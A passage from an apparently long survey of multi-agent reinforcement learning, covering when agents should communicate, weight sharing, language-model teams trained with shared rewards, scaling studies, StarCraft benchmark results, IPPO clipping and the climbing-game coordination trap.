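Independent agents did better overall than agents that shared with everyone at any distance. Du and colleagues attribute this to agents picking up irrelevant knowledge from teammates with other goals. Many of the differences in the table are small compared with the variation between episodes (standard deviations of 81 to 114 steps).

Agents that shared with same-goal partners at any distance learned fastest, but their performance later declined. Agents that shared with same-goal partners only within a limited range learned more slowly for the first 1,300 episodes, then kept improving and had the best results by episode 2,500.

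Constant merging may explain the decline. If α is 0.01 and two agents share at every step, each exchange removes about 2% of the difference between their weights. After a 400-step episode, almost none of the original difference remains, and the agents differ mainly in what they learned separately in the meantime. They are then almost a single learner, which is the danger Nunes and Oliveira described. Agents with a range limit merge only when they come within range of each other.

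The experiment was small, and larger versions of it give mixed support. When a fourth agent joined as a partner for agent 3, sharing raised agent 3's average from 166 steps to 176 and the fourth agent's from 87 to 101. With ten agents in a 20×20 grid, sharing with same-goal partners in range improved the success rate by 20% over independent learning. Du and colleagues did not test the other sharing rules there, so the benefit of the range limit in larger teams is unknown.

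Sharing weights also takes far more airtime than sharing observations. Sending a network with only 10,000 weights takes 320,000 bits, as much as 156 of the search drones' messages.

### Choosing partners and moments

Unrestricted sharing did badly in a larger experiment with messages, too. Jiang and Lu (2018), in *Learning Attentional Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation*, trained 50 agents to cover 50 landmarks. Their method, ATOC, works as follows:

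1. Every 15 steps, a small network reads the agent's summary of its observation and intended action, and estimates whether communication would help.
2. If so, the agent forms a group with a limited number of agents it can see, giving preference to the nearest.
3. The group members exchange summaries for the next 15 steps and use them to adjust their actions.
4. During training, a critic compares the group's actions with those the members would have chosen without messages. The small network learns to predict this difference.

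ATOC agents covered 92% of the landmarks, compared with 22% for agents trained without messages. Two methods in which every agent shared with all the others covered only 12% and 16%. Jiang and Lu argue that such methods make it hard to pick out the useful messages, like one from a nearby agent heading for the same landmark. When they switched off ATOC's messages after training, the agents still covered 40%, apparently because training with messages had taught them to coordinate better.

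*Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018) describes IC3Net, which has a gate, a small network that decides at each step whether an agent sends a message. The gate learns by trial and error from the agent's reward. In a predator-prey task, predators competing for the prey learned to stop sending once they had reached it. Cooperating predators sent almost all the time, since sending carried no penalty in these experiments and they had little reason to hold messages back. Singh and colleagues suggest leaving the gate permanently open in such cooperative tasks.

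*Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) presents GVQ, a method that deducts 0.1 from the team's reward for each message and adds a training penalty for opening the gate. GVQ also replaces each message with the closest of 16 learned patterns, so a drone sends only the pattern's number, which takes four bits.

Farooq and Iqbal tested GVQ on a simulated search-and-rescue task in a 20×20 grid. Each of four agents saw a 5×5 area, and some obstacles moved.

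| When agents send | Success rate | Bits per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 13.8% | 0 |
| At random moments | 22.1% | 1,400 |
| On a fixed schedule | 26.5% | 850 |
| Always, with full observations | 35.2% | 2,800 |
| When GVQ's gate opens | 38.8% | 800 |

GVQ used 71% fewer bits than full sharing and succeeded slightly more often. GVQ and the fixed schedule used nearly the same number of bits, so comparing them shows the value of good timing. GVQ agents sent most of their messages around events such as finding a target, and almost none during routine movement. Without either penalty, GVQ used 2,891 bits and succeeded 35.2% of the time, much like full sharing.

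Despite these savings, GVQ's traffic rose from 420 to 2,101 bits per episode as teams grew from two to eight agents, or from 210 to 263 bits per agent. Its success rate fell from 45% to 32%. GVQ also relies on centralised training and shared parameters, which give all agents the same 16 patterns. Independent learners would first have to agree on what the patterns mean.

### The cost of deciding

An agent with a gate must run it at every step, even when it sends nothing. GVQ's networks have 1.4 million parameters, compared with 1.2 million for full sharing. Gates can also be hard to train, because trial and error gives noisy feedback about single messages. *Early to Share, Late to Save* (2026) instead uses labels assigned in hindsight and reports more stable training.

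Some gates need information from other agents. In *When to Communicate* (Kaman, 2026), each agent condenses its memory into eight probabilities that represent its beliefs about the world. An agent sends a message to a teammate when their beliefs at the previous step differed by more than a set threshold. With ten predators on a 20×20 grid, this rule succeeded 42% of the time at its best threshold, compared with 31% for IC3Net. On a smaller grid with five predators, IC3Net did better. Predators without messages never succeeded on either grid.

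A simulator can compare the agents' beliefs directly, but a real drone would have to receive its teammate's beliefs before deciding whether to send a message. Beliefs made up of eight 32-bit numbers take 256 bits, 64 times as many as a GVQ message.

A drone can avoid this by looking only at its own beliefs. Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, simulated four agents searching a 50×50 grid for a target. Each agent kept a probability b(c) for every cell c and measured its uncertainty by the entropy

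H = −Σ b(c) log b(c)

Under a hand-set rule, an agent sent a message only when its entropy had changed by at least 0.20 since its last message. This cut the number of messages by more than 98% compared with sending at every step, and it also gave the agents more accurate beliefs.

Constant sharing makes agents count the same evidence repeatedly. In Farr and colleagues' simulation, each message lists the sender's five most likely cells. The receiver adds a weighted average of the incoming probabilities to its own, then rescales the total to 1. Suppose all four drones give the same five cells a combined probability of 10%, and none of them sees anything new. After one exchange, this rises to 0.2/1.1, or 18%. After ten exchanges it is 99%, and all four drones fly to the same place on almost no evidence.

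Receivers with memory also need fewer messages. *R-MADDPG for Partially Observable Environments and Limited Communication* (Wang, Everett and How, 2019) trained two agents to reach a goal at the same moment. Each agent learned the other's position only from messages. Agents with memory did better with a shared limit of 20 messages per episode than agents without memory did with 200, which was enough for both to send at every step.

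For some tasks, sensors can replace radio reports. The drones in *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (2026) measure the positions and speeds of up to six neighbours with LiDAR, a laser range sensor, and send no messages. This works only for neighbours in view, and a drone cannot use LiDAR to learn what a teammate has seen elsewhere.

### When one number is enough

Very small messages can make a large difference to agents that learn separately. In *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026) simulated buildings that share an electricity grid. Each building can draw power from the grid, use its battery or postpone demand, but the buildings' total average consumption must stay below a limit c.

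Each of the N buildings keeps a number λᵢ that works like a price on grid power, and its policy uses this number as an input. If eᵢ is the building's latest consumption, it updates its price in two stages:

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + α(eᵢ − c/N))

λᵢ ← λᵢ + ε(average of neighbours' λ − λᵢ)

The first stage raises the price when the building uses more than an equal share of the limit. The second moves the price towards the neighbouring buildings' prices, which requires each building to send one number per step.

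Without the second stage, an equal share of the limit was too little for buildings with twice the normal demand. Their prices rose to the maximum, and they met the limit only by postponing demand indefinitely. With the second stage and the same policies, buildings with lower demand left more of the limit to the others, and the team met both the limit and its demand. The cost was within 0.2% of a central controller's, and the method worked with up to 1,000 buildings.

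Amaya-Corredor and colleagues fixed the meaning of the number in advance, so the agents did not have to invent a code. The method also assumes that one agent's actions never change another agent's state. This assumption fails when search drones block each other or when one picks up the hiker another was flying towards.

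## Teams of language models as the team grows

Agents built on language models can write to each other in English, so they don't have to invent a code. They still have to learn when a message is worth sending and how to use the ones they receive. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small language models to do this in teams of four, then tested them in teams of up to sixteen.

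### Messages that wait to be read

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In these experiments, each agent can generate up to 8,192 tokens per problem, including its private reasoning. It acts through tools, which are commands that it writes and the surrounding software carries out. Two tools handle most of the communication:

- message(to, text) sends a text to one teammate or to all of them.
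- read_messages() returns the messages the agent has not yet read.

A message reaches the inbox at once, but the recipient sees only a notice with the number of unread messages from each sender, and chooses whether to open them. The software splits long stretches of writing into pieces of at most 1,024 tokens and inserts notices between them, so a message can still wait while its recipient finishes the current piece. No agent has a fixed role or turn, and each continues as soon as its own command returns. Agents get new names for every problem, so they cannot form a habit such as always reporting to agent 1.

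All members of a team receive the same reward:

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × tokens generated / tokens allowed)

S is 1 if at least one agent gives the correct answer and 0 otherwise. Four agents may generate a total of 32,768 tokens. A successful team earns 0.875 if it uses half of them and 0.75 if it uses them all. A failed team earns 0 however few it uses, so giving up early brings no benefit. Messages carry no separate penalty, but the tokens used to write them and to call the tools count toward the total.

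Eight teams attempt each training problem separately. Each team's score is its reward minus the average of the eight rewards, divided by their standard deviation, and training applies this score to every token the team generated. If two teams earn 0.9 and six fail, the successful teams score about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. Everything the successful teams wrote becomes more likely, including messages that made no difference. In a larger team, each agent has less influence on the reward, so the score is a less reliable measure of whether that agent behaved well.

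### Why size hurts in one task and helps in the other

In the first task, each agent receives a private number from 1 to 99, and at least one agent must list everybody's numbers in ascending order. Suppose each transfer of a number, which includes sending, reading and recording it, succeeds independently with probability q. In a team of N agents, a given recipient then has everything with probability

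q^(N−1)

At q = 0.95, a single recipient's chance of completing the list falls from 0.86 with four agents to 0.46 with sixteen. To keep it at 0.86 with sixteen agents, 99% of transfers would have to succeed. The team's chance is somewhat higher, because only one agent has to complete the list, but it is at most N × q^(N−1), which also shrinks towards zero as the team grows. If two agents never send their numbers, nobody can complete the list, however many recipients there are.

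In the second task, the agents search a tree of rooms for an exit. Each junction has three doors leading deeper, and the next junction is ten moves away. After three levels there are 27 end rooms, one of which is the exit. Every agent starts in the same place in its own copy of the tree, and the team succeeds as soon as one agent gets out. A full search can take 780 moves, usually more than one agent can afford. If each agent alone succeeds with probability p, N independent attempts succeed with probability

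1 − (1 − p)^N

If each agent succeeds independently with probability 0.3, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 0.76 with four agents to above 0.99 with sixteen. The larger team does better without any messages, which leaves little room for communication to improve the result.

Messages also take up room in each agent's context, the text its model can process at once. If every agent in a team of N broadcasts once, the team makes N(N − 1) deliveries, as the drones do, and each agent receives N − 1 messages. With 500-token reports, each agent receives 7,500 tokens in a team of 16 and 31,500 in a team of 64, which would nearly fill the search agents' 32,768-token context. Agents must also keep track of who has reported. There are 8 possible combinations of who has and hasn't reported with three teammates and 32,768 with fifteen, so an agent needs a general rule, such as waiting for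 everyone to report.

### Combining private numbers

Teams of four untrained Qwen3 models, each with 0.6 billion parameters, solved the number task 1.6% of the time. After 200 training updates, Jha and colleagues' teams solved it 93% of the time. The researchers also tested two other ways of training communicating teams. Agents that learned by imitating their own successful teams reached 35%, and agents rewarded only for their own correct lists reached 13%.

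Early in training, about half the teams had an agent that never sent its number. By the end, in about 80% of teams, each agent broadcast its number exactly once, usually before reading anything. The agents' instructions included an example broadcast, so they had to learn to use broadcasts reliably but did not have to discover them. In 71% of the teams that failed during the second half of training, an agent had received every number but copied one incorrectly into its answer.

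The same policy solved 55% of problems with eight agents and about 18% with twelve, while imitation solved 2% with eight. All methods struggled with sixteen. This decline is steeper than the formula predicts for a fixed q. If a single recipient succeeds 93% of the time with four agents, then q is about 0.976, which would give 84% with eight agents and 77% with twelve. Each number must therefore have become less likely to appear correctly in the answer as the team grew. Lack of room in the messages probably doesn't explain this, because a typical message late in training was only 41 characters long. The agents had trained only on lists of four, and longer lists give them more chances to lose track or miscopy.

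### Searching for the exit

For the search task, Jha and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter model and first trained it on demonstrations by scripted explorers. Communicating teams of four then reached the exit in 89.6% of trials, compared with 70.3% for teams trained without messages.

That comparison probably overstates the value of messages. The teams without messages started from a model that had learned from demonstrations with messages, and they never adapted well to losing them. Every agent sees the doors in the same order, and the agents on these teams tended to crowd through the first one, so they did badly when the exit was behind the third. Agents that had learned to search alone spread almost evenly over the three doors. Four of them working independently succeeded in 80.2% of trials, about 9 percentage points below the communicating team.

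This comparison with independent attempts is fairer because both kinds of agent trained on the same problems, with the same number of practice attempts and the same token allowance per agent. The table shows how much higher the communicating team's success rate was at each size.

| Number of agents | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over independent attempts (percentage points) | −8.3 | +4.7 | +9.4 | +7.3 | +0.5 | −1.6 | 0.0 |

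After correction for multiple comparisons, the gain from messages was statistically significant at six agents but not at four. With eight or more agents, independent attempts nearly always succeeded, so messages could add little. Messages mainly let a smaller team perform like a larger one, with four communicating agents doing almost as well as six independent ones.

The agents sent two kinds of message, both taken from the demonstrations. In a claim, an agent announced which branch it was about to search, and in a report, it declared a branch empty. Claims often came too late to prevent overlap at the start, because all four agents announced a branch before reading anything, and 40% of these first claims duplicated a teammate's. Reports were always true when the agent had seen every room in the branch, but agents sometimes declared a branch empty after seeing half of it or less, and 13%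 of those branches contained the exit. Teams in which an agent read one of these false reports succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 89% for the other teams.

Without the demonstrations, communicating teams succeeded in only 13.5% of trials, slightly less often than independent agents with the same training. Although the agents shared a language, 84% of these teams sent no messages at first, and 59% still sent none by the end of training.

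### Why individually rewarded agents fell silent

In the number task, an agent that sends its number helps its teammates complete their lists but does nothing for its own. If one agent sends nothing while the others share their numbers, only that agent can have every number. Late in training with individual rewards, agents that never sent a message were right 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that sent at least one, but the silent agents' teams were less likely to succeed. Training also scored each agent against all 32 agents that attempted the same problem, including its teammates, so helping a teammate raised the average that the helper had to beat.

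Jha and colleagues compare this to a public goods game, in which everyone benefits if all contribute, but each player does better by letting the others contribute. Under individual rewards, more and more agents read their teammates' numbers before sending their own, and many never sent them. By the second half of training, 74% of failed teams included an agent that had sent no message. A team reward removes the conflict because an agent gains whenever any teammate answers correctly.

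The silent agents do not seem to have planned to stay silent. In their written reasoning, they mentioned rewards in 1% of turns and intended to send their number in 47%. Incoming messages appear to have distracted many of them. When a teammate's message interrupted an agent's first turn, the agent never sent anything in 54% of cases, compared with 16% for other agents. Agents trained with the team reward learned to think briefly and send their number before any message could interrupt them.

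Individual rewards worked well in the search task, where teams reached the exit in 90.6% of trials. An agent can find the exit alone, but a teammate's report that a branch is empty saves it time. Claiming a branch may also help the sender by keeping others out of it. The agents' interests still differed slightly, since only the first one out earned a reward. But they had already learned from the demonstrations to send messages, so the result shows that individual rewards did not stop them from sharing information, not that such rewards could have taught them to share it.

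### One policy in every agent

None of these agents learns independently, because all members of a team share parameters, even when they receive individual rewards. They therefore all acquire at the same moment any habit such as broadcasting before reading, as with the shared network in the light-switch puzzle.

Jha and colleagues also used small models and only two tasks, and ran training once per condition. They tested each trained policy with six random seeds, which shows how much its results vary between tests, but a second training run might have produced a different policy.

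### Larger models on equal budgets

A team that talks for several rounds uses far more computation than one model that answers once. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, examined nine published studies to see how much this matters. Communicating teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those gains disappeared when the single model could also make several attempts. In one of the studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 71.5% for five debating agents and 74.7% for a majority vote among five answers without debate. If all agents receive the same question and documents, their messages cannot add facts, though they can prompt further reasoning. In the number task, each agent holds a fact that the others lack, so voting cannot replace messages.

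*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the six sets of tasks included financial analysis, web research and software repair. Single agents and teams had equal budgets, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial.

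| Structure | Tasks solved | Turns | Extra turns | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Separate agents, answers combined | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 |
| Agents debating as equals | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 |
| Coordinator and workers | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 |
| Coordinator, workers and direct messages | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 |

Error amplification here estimates, from records of the agents' work, how much extra work their coordination failures caused. A value of 17.2 does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers, since separate agents failed 63% of tasks and single agents 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. The separate agents were also at a disadvantage compared with Jha and colleagues' independent searchers, because the program that combined their answers joined them together without comparing them or taking a vote, whereas a search succeeds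 if any one agent finds the exit.

On average, then, communication made up for the losses from splitting the work, but teams that communicated did barely better than a single agent. Results varied widely between tasks. In financial analysis, a coordinator could send workers to study news, company filings and operations in parallel, and the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. In a crafting game based on Minecraft, each step depended on the one before, and every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70% in relative terms.

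Because the token budget is fixed, the extra turns leave fewer tokens for each turn. A single agent had about 670 tokens per turn, while the team with a coordinator and direct messages had about 110. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns grew roughly in proportion to (n + 0.5)^1.724 for n agents. Extrapolating to ten agents gives 157 turns, or about 30 tokens per turn on the same budget. However, the curve averages over very different team structures, and in a separate test one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, kept improving up to seven agents.

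### Splitting up data and sharing progress

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder version of the number task on models with no special training in teamwork, dividing the data for 30 computing problems among 2 to 100 agents. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded 61% of the time with two agents and 18% with a hundred. Success remained highest for finding a maximum or a total, at 41% with a hundred agents. It fell to zero with fifty agents on tasks such as sorting, where any agent may need data from any other.

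Larger teams had more data to process, which makes a task harder even without communication. To separate this effect from that of communication, Liu and colleagues gave all the data to one agent. On the sorting-type tasks, a single GPT-OSS-120B agent holding ten agents' data succeeded 60% of the time, while ten agents that split the data succeeded 9% of the time. Agents submitted an answer too early in 37% of the runs whose records Liu and colleagues analysed, disagreed on the answer in 30%, and received all the data but miscalculated in 29%. Some runs had more than one of these problems. Jha and colleagues' training largely fixed agents' failure to gather the numbers, but agents still made mistakes in using them.

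Communication paid off much more when agents could build on each other's partial results. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, explain why with a task that has several stages. Let Xᵢⱼ be the time agent i would need for stage j. Independent agents finish when the fastest of them has completed every stage alone, while a team that shares each breakthrough moves on as soon as anyone completes a stage:

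T_independent = minᵢ Σⱼ Xᵢⱼ

T_team = Σⱼ minᵢ Xᵢⱼ

Suppose one agent would need 2 hours for the first stage of a task and 9 for the second, and another would need 8 and 3. Either would take 11 hours alone, but together they need only 5, because the first agent can finish the first stage in 2 hours and the second agent can then finish the second in 3. If the task had only one stage, sharing progress would save no time over working separately and taking the first result. The gain also depends on the agents recognising progress, passing it on without delay, and continuing to try different approaches afterwards.

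Park and colleagues tested this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that signal when a level is complete. Teams of five Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents with a shared log solved 8.0% of games, compared with 2.2% for the best of five independent agents. The team used nearly twice as many output tokens as the five independent agents. Matching the team's score took 33 independent agents, which used almost five times as many tokens as the team. The gain came from only four of the 25 games. In one of them, the team succeeded in 65% of trials, while a single agent failed in all 64 attempts.

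Communicating teams had no advantage when resources were short. Independent agents led until each had generated about 400,000 tokens, because the teams spent their early effort on coordination. When five agents had to share one agent's allowance of moves in two of the games, they did worse than a single agent. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of computer tasks in which agents often cannot check partial solutions, pairs of communicating agents solved 60.7% of tasks and pairs of independent agents solved 62.4%. Park and colleagues ran only a few trials of that test, so the small difference may be due to chance.

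### Learning from peers for one's own reward

*From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) studies language models that are closer to independent learners. Each agent pursues its own reward and learns from its own history, though the model's weights stay fixed. In the main controlled test, ten agents repeatedly chose among 25 options with unknown average payoffs. Before choosing, an agent could look at a peer's last choice and its payoff. Looking and choosing drew on the same allowance of 4,096 tokens per round.

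A simple algorithm without a language model earned more reward when it could observe peers. With each of three language models, agents that could observe peers showed no clear advantage over agents that learned alone with equal resources. Their reward per token was 30% to 52% lower, although only the largest drop was statistically significant. The agents copied good choices. For GPT-OSS-20B, the copied option was better than anything the agent had found for itself in 93% of comparable cases. But once its agents could see good options, they converged on them and stopped looking for better ones. Qwen3-14B agents sometimes used so many tokens deciding whom to observe that they ran out before choosing an option. They completed a choice in only 81% of rounds, compared with 98% without peers. Reserving half the tokens for the choice did not make observing peers worthwhile, and neither did requiring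 agents to explore on their own in some rounds.

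## StarCraft units trained without messages

Messages help an agent little when it can already see most of what its teammates see. This is often the case in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a widely used benchmark for cooperative reinforcement learning, and teams without messages win most of its battles. The benchmark is therefore useful for examining the case for independent learning.

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) presents a benchmark built from battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's scripted program controls the enemy. At each step, an agent can move in one of four directions, attack an enemy in range, or stop. A unit can see up to a distance of 9 and shoot up to a distance of 6. It sees the position, health and type of every unit in view, as well as its teammates' last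 actions, but it can't tell a distant teammate from a dead one. The agents can't send each other messages. The team earns rewards for damaging enemies, killing them and winning.

The 14 maps require different tactics. Units usually do best by shooting one enemy at a time without wasting shots on a target that is about to die. On the Corridor map, six Zealots must block a narrow passage so that 24 Zerglings cannot surround them. In the first experiments, IQL did poorly on four of the five easiest maps, while QMIX won more than 95% of games on all five.

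### How IPPO limits each change

Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, got much better results from independent agents by using IPPO. Each agent learns as follows:

1. It plays a batch of games with its current policy, π_old.
2. For every action a that it took after an observation o, it calculates the advantage A, which is how much better things turned out than it had estimated.
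3. It adjusts its policy to increase the average of min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ).
4. It discards the batch and plays a new one.

Here ρ = π_new(a | o) / π_old(a | o) is the new probability of the action divided by the old one. The clip function replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer limit. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues set ε to 0.2, so making an action that turned out well more likely improves the objective only until its probability has risen by 20%, and making one that turned out badly less likely helps only until its probability has fallen by 20%. Taking the minimum ensures that training can still correct a probability that has moved the wrong way.

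In the lobby and canteen example, robot 2 went from choosing the lobby on 80% of days to 30%. With clipping, training on a batch in which the lobby did badly stops lowering its probability once it reaches 64%. Reaching 30% would take five batches, and robot 1 could adjust after each one. The limit is not strict, because one change to a network's weights affects many probabilities. Clipping also protects less in large teams. If each of four teammates becomes 20% more likely to take a certain action, the probability that all four take it roughly doubles (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1). With 26 teammates, it could rise more than a hundredfold.

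Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested clipping on six maps. Without policy clipping, the agents did poorly on all six. A similar limit on changes to the value estimate helped only on some maps, including Corridor. Lowering the learning rate instead of clipping the policy did not have the same effect.

They suggest that clipping makes the agents' surroundings less non-stationary by suppressing disastrous updates. The experiment fits this explanation but does not establish it, because PPO also uses clipping to stabilise the learning of a single agent. A stronger test would be to train one unit alongside teammates with fixed policies and see whether clipping mattered less. IPPO also discards old games, so it avoids the outdated records that trouble independent Q-learners, but this cannot explain the effect of clipping because the unclipped version discards them too.

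### Two sets of win rates

IPPO beat QMIX and the MAPPO results available at the time on three hard maps. On Corridor, one of these maps, IPPO won 80% of games and MAPPO won none.

Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* that these IPPO results were still worse overall than QMIX's. But in their own experiments, where they tuned both methods with equal effort, IPPO's median win rate was higher than QMIX's on 19 of 23 maps, the same on two and lower on two. The table compares the two studies. The MAPPO column gives the better of two versions that Yu and colleagues tested.

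| Battle | IPPO, Schroeder de Witt | IPPO, Yu | MAPPO, Yu | QMIX, Yu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 80% | 98% | 100% | 84% |
| 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots | 60% | 84% | 88% | 9% |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 Stalkers and 6 Zealots | 90% | 83% | 84% | 83% |
| 27 Marines against 30 | – | 70% | 94% | 39% |
| 10 Marines against 11 | – | 93% | 97% | 95% |

MAPPO's win rate on Corridor rose from 0% in the earlier results to 100% here, so how researchers implement a method can matter more than whether it uses central information. Results also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across IPPO's six runs on the Hydralisk map. IPPO and MAPPO did about equally well on most maps, but MAPPO did clearly better in the battle with 27 Marines, where each agent has the most teammates to keep track of.

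### One network and overlapping views

The IPPO agents in both studies were not fully independent learners, because they shared the parameters of their policy and value networks. Yu and colleagues found that sharing parameters made learning more efficient. The win rates therefore show that a team can do well without messages or a central value estimate, but they do not show that its members can learn separately.

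The units also have little to tell each other. A unit can shoot enemies up to a distance of 6 and see them up to a distance of 9, so any teammate within 3 of it can see every enemy it can shoot. Two units standing 3 apart share 79% of their fields of view. This may be why messages made almost no difference in Pina and colleagues' StarCraft battle.

Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) found in *SMACv2* that units on some maps hardly need to see the battle. They trained agents that knew only their own identity and how many steps had passed. On four maps, including one with 24 units on each side, such agents trained with MAPPO did as well as agents with normal sight. Every battle on a map starts the same way, so the agents could learn a fixed sequence of moves. On all but four maps, MAPPO or QMIX could produce a good policy of this kind. Three of those four are the hard maps on which IPPO first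 stood out, so memorised moves do not explain its best results.

### Battles that are harder to memorise

SMACv2 is a new version of the benchmark with random teams and starting positions. Units also have different sight and attack ranges, based on the original game. Agents that ignored their observations could not learn a good policy on any of its maps. IPPO and MAPPO performed almost identically, which suggests central information during training still brought little benefit. QMIX generally did better than both, and led by a wide margin on two maps. All the methods won few games when 20 units faced 23.

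Ellis and colleagues also made a variant in which a unit may have information its teammates lack. The first unit to spot an enemy can always see that enemy when in range, but each teammate can see it only with probability p. QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some of the maps with p = 1, but they struggled to reach even modest win rates with p = 0 and did little better with p = 0.5. The difference between p = 0 and p = 1 roughly indicates how much perfect reports of enemy positions could help. Ellis and colleagues did not test IPPO or a team with a message channel on this variant.

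Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, question whether the redesign hid more information from teammates. They trained IPPO and MAPPO agents with separate networks on 12 StarCraft-style maps, nine in the old style and three in the new. They measured whether adding one agent's observations and history to a teammate's own history helped predict the teammate's action. This information helped on 67% of the maps in each style.

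This is weak evidence that messages would help. An agent without messages chooses its action from its own history, so a teammate's history would not help anyone predict that action if they already knew the agent's own history exactly. A positive result probably comes from imperfect estimates. Tessera and colleagues' results on memory are easier to interpret, since agents with memory did better on all 12 maps. Across the 37 tasks in their study, which also included card and cooking games, memory helped on only 16.

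Lee, Oh and Lee (2026) found mixed results in *TABX*, a newer battle simulator where units see only what is in front of them and bushes can hide enemies. IPPO beat MAPPO in three of eight scenarios, including two designed so that agents could judge their situation from what they saw. In scenarios where enemies started out of sight, MAPPO's central critic estimated the value of the situation more accurately.

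IPPO's success in StarCraft also depends on frequent rewards. When agents are rewarded only at the end of a battle, they learn very little from most early games. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) reports that, with sparse rewards, IPPO won no games with three Marines against three. With the usual rewards for damage and kills, it won 100% of games on that map in both earlier studies.

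### The climbing game

Independent learners can fail even when nothing is hidden, as in the climbing game introduced by Claus and Boutilier. One player chooses a row of a three-by-three table, the other chooses a column, and both receive the number in the chosen cell.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| Row 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 |
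| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |

The best outcome is 11, but while the column player is choosing at random, row 1 has the worst average and row 3 has the best. The column averages are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7, so both players drift towards their third option, where the reward is 5. The row player may then switch to row 2, which gives 6 against column 3, after which the column player can raise the reward to 7 by moving to column 2. Neither player can improve on 7 alone, and if just one of them switches to its first option, both receive −30.

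In this trap, called relative overgeneralisation, an agent judges an action by how well it works with many partner actions, including ones that a good partner would avoid. If the column player splits its other choices equally, row 1 is the best choice only when the column player chooses column 1 more than 61% of the time. In some games, such as the congestion games used to model traffic, certain independent learners are guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but the outcome with a payoff of 7 here is also an equilibrium.

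Central information during training does not necessarily help. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares independent learners with learners that have a central critic. A central critic can learn that row 1 and column 1 together give a reward of 11, but each player still updates its policy using the average over its partner's choices. The two methods change the policies in the same direction on average, and in the experiments both settled on row 3 and column 3.

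Schroeder de Witt and colleagues showed that IPPO can have the same problem in a hunting game that penalizes failed coordination. They found no sign of it in StarCraft, perhaps because units can coordinate through a sequence of easy decisions instead of a single difficult one. For example, one unit can start shooting, and the others can see this and join in.

The rewards in StarCraft also make the trap unlikely. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes SMACv2's payoffs as nearly monotonic, meaning that a teammate's actions rarely turn an agent's good action into a bad one. A method designed to escape traps like the one in the climbing game did only slightly better than QMIX on SMACv2. Good results in StarCraft are therefore weak evidence of how agents would perform on tasks with a heavy penalty for acting alone,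 such as Pina and colleagues' predator-prey game, where independent agents needed messages to earn a positive reward.

### Learning to forgive a partner's mistakes

An independent learner can avoid the trap by giving less weight to bad results, which its partner may have caused. The most extreme version, distributed Q-learning, raises an action's value after a good result but never lowers it. In the climbing game, the row player's values become 11, 7 and 5, and the column player's become 11, 7 and 6. Both players choose their first option and earn 11.

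Hysteretic Q-learning is less extreme. As *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, it uses the error from ordinary Q-learning, here called δ, but has two learning rates, with α larger than β:

Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + αδ if δ is positive, and Q(o, a) + βδ if δ is negative

Suppose β is a tenth of α and the partner keeps choosing at random. The row player's values for options 1, 2 and 3 then settle around 6.7, 4.8 and 4.2, and the column player's around 6.7, 3.3 and 5.4, so both now prefer their first option. If β is half of α, the row player's values settle around −1.6 for row 1 and 2.5 for row 3, and it again prefers row 3 to row 1.

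PPO can also be made optimistic. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), an optimistic version of MAPPO found the best outcome of the climbing game, while the ordinary version converged to a payoff of 7.

Optimism misleads agents when a good result is due to luck. Suppose choosing row 3 and column 3 together gives a reward of 20 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, which still averages 5. Under distributed Q-learning, both players come to value their third option at 20 and keep choosing it, although choosing their first options together would give them 11 every time. Hysteretic learners with β at a tenth of α make the same mistake. Against a random partner, they value their third options at about 9.5 and 10.7, compared with 6.7 for their first. Once both choose the third option every time, their estimate of its value rises to about 15.

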